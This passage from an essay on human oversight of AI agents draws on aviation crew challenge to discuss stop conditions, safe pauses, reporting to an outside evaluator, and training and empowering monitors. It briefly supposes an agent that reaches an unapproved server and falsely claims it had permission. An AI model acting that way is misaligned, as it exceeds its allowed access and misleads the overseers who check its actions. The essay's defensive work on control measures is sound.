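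A vaguer condition, such as "pause the agent if it does anything unusual", could make the system unworkable. If it caused 60 pauses a day at 20 minutes each, the agent would be idle for 20 hours a day, and the manager would soon get the rule abolished. For unusual but permitted behaviour, the monitor should start with the probe. The company also needs to define a safe pause, because stopping an agent halfway through moving a customer database may do more damage than letting it finish the step.

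The outside contact would be a named embedded evaluator. The company would agree in advance that monitors may, without asking their managers, send that person the time of the breach, the relevant log and a record of who restarted the agent. A standard form would keep customer data out of the message. It would also make the report part of the monitor's job, so nobody could later treat it as a leak.

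The arrangement would help with each kind of challenge. If the manager mistakenly thinks the server is on the approved list, the list will show that it isn't. If he orders the monitor to delete the log, she can report the order to someone he doesn't control. And if the agent claims it had permission, she can ignore the claim and check the list.

### Training, selection and the power to stop

One advantage of training is that a company can start with the staff it has. A monitor can learn the stop condition in an hour and practise applying it to a planted login the same day. The hospital studies suggest that teaching a specific technique works better than general encouragement, and an AI company can make the technique very specific. Skills may fade between rare incidents, as they do for pilots, but the company can plant another incident at any time to refresh them.

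Selection looks more promising here than at an airline. If a company hires one applicant in a hundred, a test that correlates only 0.2 with willingness to challenge would raise the average willingness of its hires by about half a standard deviation, more than double the gain for an airline that hires three in ten. But the company also needs people who can read code and understand models, so it has fewer candidates to choose from. It also has to keep its most outspoken employees, because if they resign or lose their jobs, the remaining staff will be less willing to challenge on average, whatever its interviewers look for.

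Teams that oversee AI may lack other things more than the willingness to speak up. Wang and 1,385 others signed a petition asking the US government to pace AI development, and Wang guessed that the signatories made up 8 to 10 per cent of staff at the leading AI companies. This suggests that many of these employees already have the attitude that assertiveness training tries to instil. It doesn't show that monitors would tell their own manager to stop that night's run, which is harder than signing a petition with a thousand colleagues.

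The strongest argument against relying on either method is that a challenge achieves nothing if the senior person ignores it and the junior can't stop the system. The first officer at Mangalore called for a go-around three times. A person monitoring an AI agent would do no better, however well trained or bold, if only her manager could pause it. Letting her pause the agent is a software change, and it would help more than a course if she has already recognized the problem and spoken up.

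The control alone isn't enough, because a monitor who fears for her job may not use it, and a manager may restart the agent five minutes later. A company could test for both in the same exercise. After the monitor pauses the agent during the planted incident, the manager would ask her to restart it, and an evaluator would record whether she refuses, whether the safety manager supports her and whether the agent stays off.
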